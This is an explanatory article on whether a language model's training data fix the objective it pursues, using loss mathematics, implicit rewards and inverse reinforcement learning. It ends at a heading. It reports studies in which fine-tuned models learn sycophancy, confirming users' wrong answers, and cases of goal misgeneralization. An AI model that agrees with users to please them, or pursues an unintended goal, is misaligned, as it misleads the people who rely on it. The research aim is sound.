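# Whether a generative model's training data determines the objective it pursues

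## What it would mean for training data to fix an objective

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other material resembling the examples in its training data. The best-known ones are large language models, which continue a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Although this definition doesn't mention a goal, people often explain the models' behaviour by goals, saying that the assistant is trying to be helpful or wants to please the user. If these explanations are right, the training data are the obvious candidate for the source of the goal. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about how far the data determine the objective, partly because they use the word "objective" for several different things.

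The same training data can fit more than one objective. Suppose a company trains an assistant on transcripts in which users state opinions that are always right, and every reply both states the truth and agrees with the user. The transcripts fit "say what is true" and "agree with the user" equally well. The two objectives lead to different replies only when a user is wrong.

### How training works

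The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes a very large and varied body of text over weeks or months. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it on a smaller set of example prompts and responses, such as transcripts of an assistant's conversations. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own outputs and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The scores are often based on human preferences.

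At each step the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Seen as a whole, it is a rule that gives each possible output a probability, given a prompt. Researchers call such a rule a policy. Pretraining and SFT adjust the model's weights, the numbers θ inside it, so as to lower the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\left(x^{(n)}_t \mid x^{(n)}_{<t}\right)$$

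Here $x^{(n)}_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the $n$-th of $N$ texts, and $x^{(n)}_{<t}$ is everything before it. The loss is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that in fact came next. Now write $p$ for the distribution of texts in the data. One line shows what lowering the loss amounts to:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[-\log P_\theta(x)\right] = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p\,\|\,P_\theta\right)$$

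The first term, the entropy of the data, does not depend on the weights. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's distribution is from the data's and is zero only when the two are the same. So minimising the loss means matching the data distribution. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, add that an exact match requires a family of models rich enough to contain the data's conditional probabilities. They also show that fine-tuning usually minimises the same loss on a different and much smaller data set, starting from the pretrained weights.

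Matching a distribution is different from picking the best answer. If a certain question in the data gets the reply "yes" nine times out of ten, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 0.33 on that reply. A model that gives it 0.99 does worse, with a loss of about 0.47, whether or not "yes" is correct. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) points out that no term in the loss refers to the world.

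The same divergence also splits up by context:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,P_\theta) = \sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim p}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\right)\right]$$

Each context counts in proportion to its frequency in the data, so a context that never occurs has no weight. Coverage, the set of prompts and situations that the data contain, is therefore central to what follows, and it is always a tiny fraction of what is possible. With a vocabulary of ten thousand tokens there are 10<sup>40</sup> possible sequences of ten tokens, while the corpus for Meta's Llama 3 models had about 15 trillion tokens. A model that matched such a corpus perfectly would give every new text a probability of zero, so a perfect match is undesirable. Useful models depart from the corpus because they use the same weights for all contexts. Aboulalaâ explains that similar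 contexts get similar internal representations, so an observation in one carries over to others. The data alone do not determine how it carries over. Whatever leads training to one solution among the many that fit the data, such as the architecture, the optimiser or the starting weights, is called inductive bias.

### Four things called the objective

The training loss is the only one of the four that developers write down as a formula, and the formula is incomplete without a data set. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) treats the target of training as a pair, a loss function and a distribution of examples, and contrasts this pair with what the developers really want.

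A model's training objective can differ from what its developers intend. Bengio and colleagues note that a model may be trained to predict the next word while its developers want accurate and helpful information, and that these two aims only partly align. More data of the same kind does not necessarily close the gap. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua imagine two self-driving systems that learn by imitating human drivers. One predicts routine trajectories on wide roads slightly better and rare hazards much worse. It has the lower loss because hazards barely affect the average, but it is the one that crashes. This kind of failure can persist even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

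In a third sense, the objective is derived from the finished model. An implicit reward is a scoring function computed from a model's probabilities, under which the model's own output distribution is optimal. It can be useful for describing the policy in terms of rewards, but one can compute it without knowing how the model works internally, so its existence is poor evidence that the model has a goal.

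The sense that matters most for safety is the effective objective, the goal that best predicts the model's choices across situations, including those its training data did not cover. The closest earlier concept is the behavioural objective, from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). This is the goal that would be recovered by a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour. The paper distinguishes it from the base objective, which is the criterion by which training selects a model, and the mesa-objective, which is the internal criterion a model uses if it searches for outputs that score well on one. Hubinger and colleagues concede that even a bottle cap has a behavioural objective, namely to behave like a bottle cap. The effective objective excludes such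 empty cases because it must predict choices in advance, but its definition leaves open whether the model represents a goal internally, or has goals at all.

For the assistant, the loss is the negative log-probability of the replies in the transcripts, and the intention is presumably truthful answers. Its effective objective stays unknown until someone tries it on other conversations. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses a three-way test that separates the candidates:

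| Situation | In the transcripts? | "Say what is true" | "Agree with the user" |
|---|---|---|---|
| User is right | Yes | Confirm | Confirm |
| User is wrong | No | Correct the user | Confirm |
| User offers no answer | No | Give the true answer | No recommendation |

Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues ran nearly this experiment in *Selective Generalization*, fine-tuning Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, on problems about greatest common divisors. In some problems the user asked for the solution, and in others the user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. The model got better at the mathematics, but it also became more likely to confirm wrong answers to mathematical questions, including ones not about divisors, and, less strongly, to questions about capital cities and medicine. The researchers counted only questions that the model answered correctly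 when asked directly, so ignorance does not explain the result. The outcome varied widely between training runs, which suggests that the data alone did not fix how far the agreement would spread.

That data set includes direct questions, for which "agree with the user" gives no guidance because the user has proposed no answer. The rival objective that fits all the data is therefore a longer rule, to solve the problem if asked and agree if the user offers an answer. Whether training favours the shorter rule of always solving the problem depends on inductive bias, and here training still produced a good deal of agreement.

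Training data includes the prompts as well as the replies. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with the same kind of replies but added a remark to each training prompt saying that the user was correct. Most of the remarks they tried reduced the model's agreement with mistaken users when the remark was later absent. But changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" in one of them removed much of the effect.

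This can also happen with data that isn't contrived. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how human preference judgments that favour replies matching the user's premise can lead a reward model to reward agreement, which optimisation then amplifies. Sycophancy and truthfulness also seem to be distinct inside models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) cites findings that the two correspond to independent directions in a model's internal activations.

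### The debate about GPT-3

In a forum debate about the base objective of GPT-3, the model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2020, alignment researchers discussed what the loss implies for prompts outside the training data. One has to know what the base objective is before claiming that GPT-3 has failed at it on a new prompt.

The obvious candidate for the objective that training data fixes is "predict the next word", but this doesn't specify what text the word comes from. "Predict the next word, supposing this is typical internet text from 2019" does specify it, but adds an assumption that is not part of the training procedure. The most faithful candidate is "predict the next word, supposing the text is a random draw from the training set, weighted as OpenAI weighted it", but this objective is undefined for any prompt that does not occur in the training set.

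Computing a loss at a prompt requires a next token, or a distribution over next tokens, to compare with the model's prediction. The training data contain neither for a prompt that is absent from them. Anyone can supply a continuation and compute its negative log-probability, but the result then depends on which continuation they choose. Suppose a user tells the assistant that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and this prompt is absent from the training data. A model inclined to agree has a high loss if the reference reply is "No, it is Canberra" and a low loss if it is "Yes, that's right", and the data do not determine which reply to use.

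One can treat the training set as a sample from a wider distribution, which would define the loss wherever that distribution assigns any probability. Baptista and colleagues start from such an assumption, taking all the text on Earth as the wider distribution. They also note that developers shift the distribution when they filter the text, remove duplicates and rebalance the sources. The wider distribution that the data represent is therefore partly stipulated.

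Participants in the debate drew different lessons. One accepted that there is no fact about what training signal GPT-3 received on text it never trained on, only about what signal it would have received. Another thought the question was badly posed and preferred to ask for a "training story", an account of what kind of model the developers hope to get and why training should produce it. A third argued that if the base objective has several reasonable readings, anyone who expects a model to pursue what it was trained for has to explain which reading it will pursue. That is a fair challenge, though it does not show that GPT-3 pursues anything.

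An essay by Conjecture, an AI safety company, describes the objective as conditional inference, which means working out how a text from the training distribution would continue after a given prompt. Such a model simulates speakers who may have goals, but it need not share those goals. In principle, this objective determines how the model should respond to new prompts. But the assistant's transcripts could come from a truthful speaker or an agreeable one, so the inference still needs some prior leaning to choose between them.

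### Three versions of the claim

The claim that training data fix a model's objective can mean any of these:

1. The data fix the best-fitting output distribution on the prompts they cover.
2. The data fix a reward function.
3. The data fix what the model pursues on new prompts.

Mathematics mostly settles version 1. The divergence is zero only at the data distribution, so two policies that differ on a covered prompt cannot both fit perfectly. A limited model family complicates this a little. Aboulalaâ notes that real families do not contain the true distribution of a language, and that the best available fit is the member closest to it. Finding several equally close members that give different outputs on covered prompts would count against version 1. Whether a particular model has come near the best fit is a separate, practical question, and its loss on fresh text from the same source is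 evidence of whether it has.

Version 2 needs proofs because it is a claim about identifiability, meaning how far unlimited data of a given kind would single out one reward function. A proof that only one reward function fits the data, apart from differences that never affect behaviour, would support the claim. Two reward functions that fit the data equally well but make different behaviour optimal elsewhere would refute it. This is called underdetermination. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if, on every training distribution, both goals make exactly the same policies optimal. In the paper's example, a model learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from an engineer's labels, all of them accurate. The model may learn to predict whether the code is correct or to predict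 what the engineer would say, and these predictions differ when bugs are too subtle for the engineer to catch. Supporters of version 2 must also state how behaviour relates to reward, since different assumptions yield different rewards from the same data.

Testing version 3 requires experiments, because proofs can show what is possible but not what training tends to produce. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, collected cases in which a system trained with a correct specification still competently pursued the wrong goal in new situations. Competence matters here because a model that simply fails on new prompts reveals little about what it pursues. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists different motives that could produce the same success in reinforcement learning: a desire for reward itself, a bundle of habits tied to particular contexts,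 or an almost arbitrary long-term goal. Observing the model on more prompts like those in training will not distinguish these motives, so *From personas to intentions* asks for evidence that does, especially from cases far from the training data.

Such evidence requires many tests. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents by more than 100 different procedures and tests each in over 250 unfamiliar environments, to see whether the procedure predicts the behaviour. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua calculate how much testing is needed to show that success on the requirements used in training extends to others. Their simplest scheme tests about 3,500 freshly drawn requirements, with ten examples each, and runs a matching set of checks on the old ones. This is enough to estimate the shortfall on the new requirements to within 0.1 on a scale from 0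 to 1, with 95% confidence. The guarantee covers only the kinds of requirements that someone knew how to write down and sample.

The answer also depends on whether "training data" means only the fine-tuning data or everything the model trained on. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) reports that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which documents they trained on beforehand. This is evidence against the claim that fine-tuning data fix what a model pursues, but not against the claim that the training data as a whole do, since they include the earlier documents. To test that broader claim, an experimenter has to keep every document the same and vary something else, such as the random seed or the architecture.

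## How a reward can be computed from a trained model

Anyone who claims that training data determine a reward function needs a way to compute a reward from a trained model. One way is to solve the formula for the best policy under a given reward for the reward itself, which takes a few lines of algebra. The result converts the trained model's probabilities into scores, which are its implicit reward. The calculation also requires some inputs that the training data don't contain.

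### From a reward to a policy and back

Developers who train a language model by reinforcement learning usually reward it for a high score and penalise it for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it stood after SFT. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A score learned from human judgments is accurate only on text like the text people judged, and without the penalty the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

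Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. For each prompt, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Writing out the divergence and putting both terms under one expectation gives

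$$-\beta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because its values need not sum to one. Dividing it by their sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, makes it one. Call the result $\pi^*$. The quantity to maximise is now

$$-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\right)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

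The second term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So there is exactly one best policy:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect which reply scores higher. Rafailov and colleagues use this to avoid training a separate reward model. They take pairs of replies where people preferred one to the other, and assume that the probability of preferring one reply depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The unknown $Z(x)$ then cancels, so they can fit the policy directly to the judgments. They also prove that, under mild assumptions and for any given reference,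 the log-ratio can express every reward function up to a term that depends only on the prompt.

### Two inputs that are not in the data

Take the assistant again, and a user who has just said something false. Suppose the reference model corrects the user half the time and agrees half the time, while the fine-tuned model corrects with probability 0.8 and agrees with probability 0.2. With $\beta=1$, the reward for correcting is $\ln(0.8/0.5)$, or 0.47, and the reward for agreeing is $\ln(0.2/0.5)$, or −0.92. The gap is $\ln 4$, about 1.39. Other choices of reference and $\beta$ give other gaps for the same fine-tuned model:

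| Reference: correct, agree | β | Reward gap in favour of correcting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1.39 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
| 0.8, 0.2 (the fine-tuned model itself) | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1 | −0.81 |

A smaller $\beta$ shrinks the gap because a weak penalty lets a small reward move the policy a long way. In the last row, the sign flips because the fine-tuned model corrects the user 80% of the time, down from the reference model's 90%. The formula therefore gives a higher reward for agreeing than for correcting, even though the fine-tuned model still corrects the user most of the time.

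If 80% of the replies to such users in an SFT data set are corrections, SFT pushes the model's probability of a correction towards 0.8. The rest of the table depends on the analyst's choices. The model from before SFT is a natural reference because training started there, but the data don't require it, and plain SFT has no $\beta$.

Under the usual Bradley–Terry model of preferences, by contrast, preference data determine the reward gap regardless of $\beta$, but the best policy depends on $\beta$. Suppose annotators preferred the correction in 80% of comparisons, which gives a reward gap of $\ln 4$. If the reference model is equally likely to correct or not, the best policy corrects with probability 0.8 when $\beta=1$. When $\beta=0.1$, the odds in favour of correcting are $4^{10}$, about a million to one.

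### Sampling temperature

Whoever runs the program that generates text can also set a sampling temperature, $T$, after training. For each token, the program raises the model's probabilities to the power $1/T$, rescales them to sum to one, and draws from the result. At $T=1$ the probabilities stay the same, lower values favour the likelier tokens, and at $T=0$ the program always picks the likeliest.

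If each of the assistant's two replies were a single token, the fine-tuned model, with the same weights and training data, would correct the user 67% of the time at $T=2$, 80% at $T=1$, 94% at $T=0.5$ and always at $T=0$. Relative to the even reference with $\beta=1$, the implied reward gap is $(\ln 4)/T$, so it rises from 0.69 at $T=2$ to 2.77 at $T=0.5$ and grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero.

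The effect on real models can be large. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. When people compared its summaries at temperature 1 with its summaries at temperature 0, they preferred the temperature-1 summaries only 17% of the time. A model trained by the log-ratio method on the same preferences was much less sensitive to temperature, so the size of the effect also depends on the training method.

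Lowering the temperature never changes how the possible next tokens rank by probability in a given context, but it can change which complete reply is most common. For example, at temperature 1 a model might start with "No" 60% of the time and "Yes" 40%. After "No" it has three ways to continue, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and after "Yes" it has only one. The "Yes" reply is then the most common, at 40% against 24% for the next. At temperature 0 the model always starts with "No", so it never gives the "Yes" reply. A statement about what a model tends to do is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the temperature.

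### Supervised fine-tuning as inverse Q-learning

Researchers usually describe pretraining and SFT as behaviour cloning, as the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) does. Behaviour cloning copies an expert's actions without inferring their purpose, whereas inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain them. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that the two approaches can coincide for language models, because SFT has the same objective as a special case of inverse Q-learning.

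The proof treats writing as a series of choices. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect from choosing token $a$ in state $s$ and continuing in the best way, where "best" includes a bonus for staying random. The value of a state is $V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$, and the best policy is

$$\pi_Q(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$$

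A language model already turns its raw scores, called logits, into probabilities by this formula, so the logits can play the part of $Q$. Because $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the value of the next state, the immediate reward must be $Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})$. Inverse Q-learning looks for the $Q$ that maximises

$$J(Q)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big)-V(s_0)\right]$$

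where $H$ is the length of the text. The sum is the reward that the expert's text earns, and $V(s_0)$ is the most that any policy could expect from that prompt, with the bonus for randomness included. So the method looks for a reward under which the expert comes as close as possible to the best.

Now add and subtract $V(s_t)$ inside the sum:

$$\sum_{t}\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big)+\sum_{t}\big(V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big)=\sum_{t}\log\pi_Q(a_t\mid s_t)+V(s_0)-V(s_H)$$

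Every value in the second sum cancels except the first and the last. The value of a finished text, $V(s_H)$, is zero, and $V(s_0)$ cancels against the term in $J$. This leaves the expected log-probability of the expert's tokens, and maximising that is the same as minimising the SFT loss.

The proof assumes that each token only extends the text, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, a finished text has no further value, and the method puts no penalty on the reward function. The first three assumptions suit text generation well. The fourth is harder to justify, since inverse reinforcement learning normally includes such a penalty because many rewards explain the same behaviour.

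Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) had already derived the link in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, in a form that shows what plain SFT leaves undetermined. Their objective is the SFT loss plus a multiple $\lambda$ of the square of the implied reward for each token. Setting $\lambda$ to zero leaves plain SFT, and nothing then constrains $V$. For example, logits of 2 and 1 give the same two probabilities as logits of 12 and 11, and so the same SFT loss, although $V$ differs by 10.

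A lemma in *From r to Q* (2024), a sequel to the log-ratio paper, shows that token-level reward functions and optimal $Q$ functions correspond one to one. The proof works backwards from the end of each text, which is possible because text generation never returns to an earlier state. The logits therefore determine a token-level reward. But the loss compares only the probabilities with the data, and these don't determine the reward because they leave $V$ free (a freedom known as potential shaping).

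Li, Vu and colleagues also prove that the error in the recovered reward is at most a constant times the error in the policy. The theorem requires a strongly convex penalty on the reward, but the equivalence with SFT assumes no such penalty, so the guarantee does not cover plain SFT.

### A reward from a half-trained checkpoint

The simplest reward that follows from the equivalence is the log-probability of each token under the fine-tuned model. It differs from $Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})$ only by value terms that cancel when summed over the text. Log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total, and a model trained on this reward can often score best by stopping early.

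Li, Vu and colleagues therefore subtract the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through SFT. This gives the log-ratio reward with $\beta=1$ and the half-trained model as reference, and it measures what the second half of SFT added. In one example, they changed a correct solution to a problem about overtime pay so that it multiplied by 2.2 instead of 1.2. The reward dropped at the wrong digit and changed little at most other tokens.

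The main experiment began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) of four pretrained models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 4B) on 100,000 prompts and replies from Open-Orca, a public data set whose replies come largely from other language models. The SFT models were then trained by reinforcement learning on the same prompts with the log-ratio reward. On three sets of instructions, GPT-4o picked the resulting models over the SFT models 55% to 67% of the time.

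In variations on the experiment, models trained with the plain log-probability as the reward, with no checkpoint subtracted, lost to their SFT versions in eleven of twelve comparisons. Putting the value terms back into the reward lowered the win rate by about 2 to 9 points, which makes sense if SFT leaves those values largely arbitrary. A halfway checkpoint worked best. An early one gave noisy and inflated rewards, and with a late one the reward shrank towards zero, as in the row of the table where the model is its own reference.

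The reward that worked differs from the one the equivalence supplies, because subtracting the checkpoint's log-probabilities changes which texts are optimal. Without that subtraction, the reward mostly made the models worse. The experiment shows that a fine-tuned model's probabilities can yield a useful signal, but it is weaker evidence that this signal is the objective the demonstrations taught. The researchers do prove that gains on the log-ratio carry over to a true reward if the two are close enough. Their bound subtracts twice the length of the text times the largest error on any token. For a text of 1,000 tokens, an error of 0.01 could cancel a gain of 20 in total reward.

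### The endogenous reward

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make a broader claim with similar mathematics. They argue that any model trained by next-token prediction, including one that has only been through pretraining, already contains a general-purpose reward model. They call its output the endogenous reward. For a complete reply it comes to

$$\hat r(x,y)=\alpha\log\pi(y\mid x)+V(x)$$

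where $\alpha$ is a scale factor and $V(x)$ depends only on the prompt. This is the log-ratio reward with a reference that gives every reply of a fixed length the same probability. In effect, a reply scores well if the model is likely to produce it.

Li, Xu and colleagues prove that if the expert behaves optimally for some true reward, apart from a controlled amount of randomness, and the model's log-probabilities are close to the expert's, then the model's reward will produce nearly the same preferences between two replies as the true reward. They do not claim to recover the true reward itself, which they state is impossible even with full knowledge of the expert's policy, since several rewards lead to the same policy. The theorem assumes a single expert with a single reward, which is a strong assumption for pretraining data because people who write web pages have many different aims.

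RM-Bench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses. The endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four purpose-trained reward models. It did well on chat and safety but reached only 49.4% on the hard comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had also been instruction-tuned, so its score can't be attributed to pretraining data alone.

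The reward also changes with the prompt. When instructed to judge as an academic would, the same model matched 77% of academic preferences and 53% of entertainment preferences. With an entertainment instruction, it matched 72% of entertainment preferences and 30% of academic ones. The researchers present this as a strength, which it is for a reward model. But it also means that the training data don't fix a single reward function, because the same weights yield many and a person has to choose among them by writing an instruction.

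They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on its own endogenous reward, and its average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. When the reward is the model's own log-probability, with $\alpha=1$ and the same model as the reference, the formula for the best policy gives a policy proportional to $\pi^{1+1/\beta}$. For the assistant with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, $\beta=1$ gives 0.94 and 0.06, the same as sampling at a temperature of 0.5. With the penalty of 0.01 used in the mathematics experiment, the exponent would be 101 if training reached the optimum, and the model would almost always give its most likely answer. Much of the gain may therefore come from making the model more consistent. Comparing the trained model with the original at a range of low temperatures would show how much.

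Li, Xu and colleagues also point out that repeating the procedure does not improve the policy further, because the new policy is already optimal for its own reward.

### Triviality bias and other tests

The most likely answer to a mathematics problem is often correct, but good writing is seldom the most predictable. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) show that without a penalty, the policy that maximises the expected log-probability in a given context puts all its weight on the most likely token. They call the resulting drift towards stock phrases triviality bias. In their experiments, the entropy of the model's choices fell steadily during training on the endogenous reward.

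Three other language models also picked out the best sentences in a large set of generated texts. The endogenous reward gave these sentences a slightly lower average score than the ordinary ones (−1.11 against −1.08). Training on this reward still improved on SFT in eight of nine writing scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so although the bias reduced variety, it didn't make the output worthless. A small penalty for diverging from the reference model probably limited the damage, as did including the data set's own reference reply to the prompt in each group of candidate texts.

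Their remedy adds a log-ratio term that compares the model after fine-tuning with the model before it. The term has less weight on tokens that are already very likely. The combined reward did better than the endogenous reward alone on all nine scores, but the log-ratio term alone did worse than SFT on all nine. In the Open-Orca experiment, however, the log-ratio helped and the plain log-probability hurt. The two studies differ in the reference model, the weighting and whether they sum or average over tokens, and averaging removes the incentive to stop early. Which reward is useful evidently depends on such choices, and the fine-tuning data do not determine them.

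Wulfmeier and colleagues checked more directly whether implicit rewards track quality. They computed rewards for replies that their models had generated and correlated them with standard measures of summarisation, translation and mathematics. For models trained by plain SFT, the correlations lay between −0.05 and 0.04, so the reward was almost unrelated to the quality of these replies. For models trained with the squared-reward term in the objective, they lay between 0.17 and 0.65. Those models were also trained partly on their own output, which the researchers found important for consistent results, so the term may not account for the whole increase.

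The log-ratio reward has weaknesses even when developers train it on explicit preferences. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares it with an explicit reward model, which adds a small output layer that reads a score from the network's internal representation. Both started from the same language models and used the same preference data and loss. When the researchers paraphrased or translated the test responses, the log-ratio reward was usually less accurate than the explicit model. On mathematics and code, which were new to both, it was as accurate or more accurate.

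Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to how training on one response affects the rewards of others. Raising a response's implicit reward means raising the probability of its particular tokens, which may not change, or may even lower, the reward of a paraphrase that uses other tokens. An explicit model relies more on internal representations, which can be similar for two responses with the same meaning. A seemingly minor design choice therefore led models trained on identical data to assign different rewards to new inputs, which is a clear case of inductive bias.

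Another of their experiments shows that a model's implicit reward can favour answers the model does not produce. They trained a small model, Pythia-1B, to tell correct from incorrect Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Its implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, but the model did not generate a single correct route. The log-ratio formula allows this. If a correct answer starts with a probability of one in a trillion and training makes it ten times likelier, its reward rises by $\beta\ln 10$, but the model will still almost never produce it. To predict what a model does from its implicit reward, one also needs the reference model.

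### Whether an implicit reward shows that a model pursues anything

The most basic objection to reading goals into these rewards is that every policy has such a reward. If a model and a reference both give every reply some probability, then for any $\beta$ the model is optimal for the reward $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, however the model came about. Even a network with random weights has an implicit reward. The proof that SFT is inverse Q-learning is equally general. It doesn't assume that the writers of the training text were pursuing anything, so it would also hold for a corpus of random keystrokes.

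Unlike an effective objective, an implicit reward also can't be used to predict how the model will respond to a new prompt. Computing the reward requires the model's probabilities for that prompt, and the reward only restates them.

A defender can reply that implicit rewards differ in content even if every model has one. A random network's implicit reward favours random text, and nobody would expect optimising it to improve a model. Optimising the rewards from the fine-tuned models raised win rates, and optimising the endogenous reward raised mathematics scores, with no new human judgments. These rewards must therefore contain information about what makes a reply good. This is a sound reply to anyone who thinks implicit rewards are just a mathematical formality, and it fits how the models learned, since competent people and other capable models wrote much of their training data.

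This does not establish that the models were pursuing those rewards. A table of historical weather also contains information that someone could use to make better plans, but the table itself does not plan. The improvement appeared only after researchers turned the probabilities into a reward and trained a model to maximise it. A model already maximising that reward could not have improved. The original model counts as optimal if the definition includes the penalty and the reference, but so does the dice-rolling program.

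## What a data set leaves open, even in unlimited supply

Every policy is optimal for some implicit reward, so finding a reward that fits a trained model is easy. To show that the data determine a reward function, one has to rule out other reward functions. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning often study this problem assuming unlimited data, so that any remaining ambiguity can't be due to a small sample.

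### Rewards that fit any behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. Later rewards count for less, by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for every step. A policy $\pi$ is optimal for the rewards $R$ if and only if, for every action $a$,

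$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0$$

The matrix $P_\pi$ holds the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and $P_a$ holds those for action $a$. The product $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ is the total reward the agent can expect from each state onwards. The inequality therefore means that the agent can't gain by taking action $a$ once and then going back to its policy.

If all rewards are zero, the left side is zero for every policy, so any behaviour is optimal. Any behaviour is also optimal under any other constant reward. The truthful assistant's transcripts therefore fit an agent that is indifferent to what it writes. More transcripts would not rule this out, since an indifferent agent may write anything.

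Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number never changes which policy is best. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states therefore lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh call this representational unidentifiability and treat it as trivial. Experimental unidentifiability arises when two rewards that differ in substance make the same behaviour optimal in the environment where the agent was observed. This is true of "say what is true" and "agree with the user" as long as users are always right.

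Whether adding a constant to the reward changes the best behaviour depends on the setting. Amin and Singh's agent never stops, so it collects the constant at every step whatever it does. But a language model can end its text, so an extra reward of 1 for each token would favour long replies over short ones.

### Potential shaping

A less obvious change to the reward is potential shaping, which moves reward between steps without changing which behaviour is optimal. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, with $\Phi=0$ for finished texts. The new reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$ is

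$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Suppose a user tells the assistant that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The assistant can reply "No, Canberra" or "Yes, Sydney", and each word is one token. The original reward is 1 for completing the correction and 0 otherwise. Let $\gamma=1$, and let $\Phi$ be 5 after "Yes" and 0 everywhere else.

| Reply | Original token rewards | Shaped token rewards | Total in both cases |
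|---|---|---|---|
| "No, Canberra" | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| "Yes, Sydney" | 0, 0 | 5, −5 | 0 |

In the shaped version, the assistant gains 5 for "Yes" and loses 5 at "Sydney", so someone who looked only at the first tokens would wrongly conclude that the reward strongly favours agreement. In general, each $\Phi$ is added once and subtracted once over a whole text, except $\Phi$ of the starting state, which is only subtracted. That term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't affect which reply is better. A claim that a model values a particular token or reasoning step therefore needs a further assumption to fix $\Phi$.

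### What demonstrations reveal

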